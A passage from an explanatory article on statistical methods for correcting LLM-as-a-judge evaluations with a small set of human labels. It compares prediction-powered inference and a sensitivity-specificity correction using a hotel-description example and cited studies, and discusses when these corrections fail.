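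Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge–human gap directly. On the 200 labelled hotels, the judge chose the machine's text 140 times and people chose it 120 times, a gap of 10 points. Subtracting this from 70% also gives 60%. A tuned version relies less on the judge:

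p = people's share in the sample + λ × (judge's share of the 2,000 − judge's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, and is about 0.39 here.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 70% | 1.0 points | 68% to 72% |
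| Sensitivity and specificity | 60% | 8.4 points | 44% to 76% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 3.8 points | 53% to 67% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 60% | 3.2 points | 54% to 66% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the right answer. Two of the three corrections are less precise than using the 200 human labels alone. Even with the best method, the judge's 2,000 verdicts add only as much information as about 34 more human labels would.

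Results on real data are similar. Chen, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 compare Claude Opus 4's answers with those of three other models, with human labels for 10% of the pairs. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, while the tuned method gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the standard formula, so it isn't clear that the judges helped.

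### When the correction fails

The sensitivity and specificity correction works badly when a judge's verdicts barely predict people's choices. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is then close to zero, so it magnifies every error. For GPT-5.2's comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.14, so dividing by 0.14 multiplies errors by about seven.

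*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that collecting more verdicts from the judge reduces the uncertainty in the observed share but not the uncertainty from the human labels. In the hotel example, unlimited verdicts would lower the standard error only from 8.4 points to 7.9.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be before this correction is more precise than the human labels alone. When people are evenly split and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, both must be at least 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot answers. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of a large set of chatbot comparisons. The paper's remedy is to train a second program to predict which of the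 judge's verdicts will match people's, and to use only those.

The labelled pairs also have to resemble the rest, but the two methods require different things to stay the same. Suppose the company labels city hotels and then studies country hotels, where people choose the machine's text 30% of the time. If sensitivity and specificity do not change, the judge will choose it for 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.475 × 0.7 = 59% of the country hotels. Subtracting the old 10-point gap gives 49% instead of 30%. The sensitivity and specificity formula gives the correct 30%, which is why Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it.

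That formula fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose people still choose the machine's text 60% of the time, but a new writing model produces text that the judge favors more strongly, and specificity falls from 0.525 to 0.40. The judge then chooses the machine's text 75% of the time, and the formula with the old specificity estimates that people choose it 73% of the time instead of 60%. For preferences, error rates probably change between sets of texts, because a biased judge makes more mistakes on closely matched pairs than on one-sided ones.

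*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the checks it proposes would not detect a mismatch between the labelled answers and the rest, and finds that corrections can become unstable when there are few labels. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that the choice of pairs to label does not depend on earlier results. Researchers who label more pairs where the first results look close need a method designed for that.

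Even a successful correction changes only the overall proportion. The hotel company would learn that people prefer the machine's description for about 60% of its hotels, but it would not learn which of the judge's 1,400 choices for the machine were wrong.
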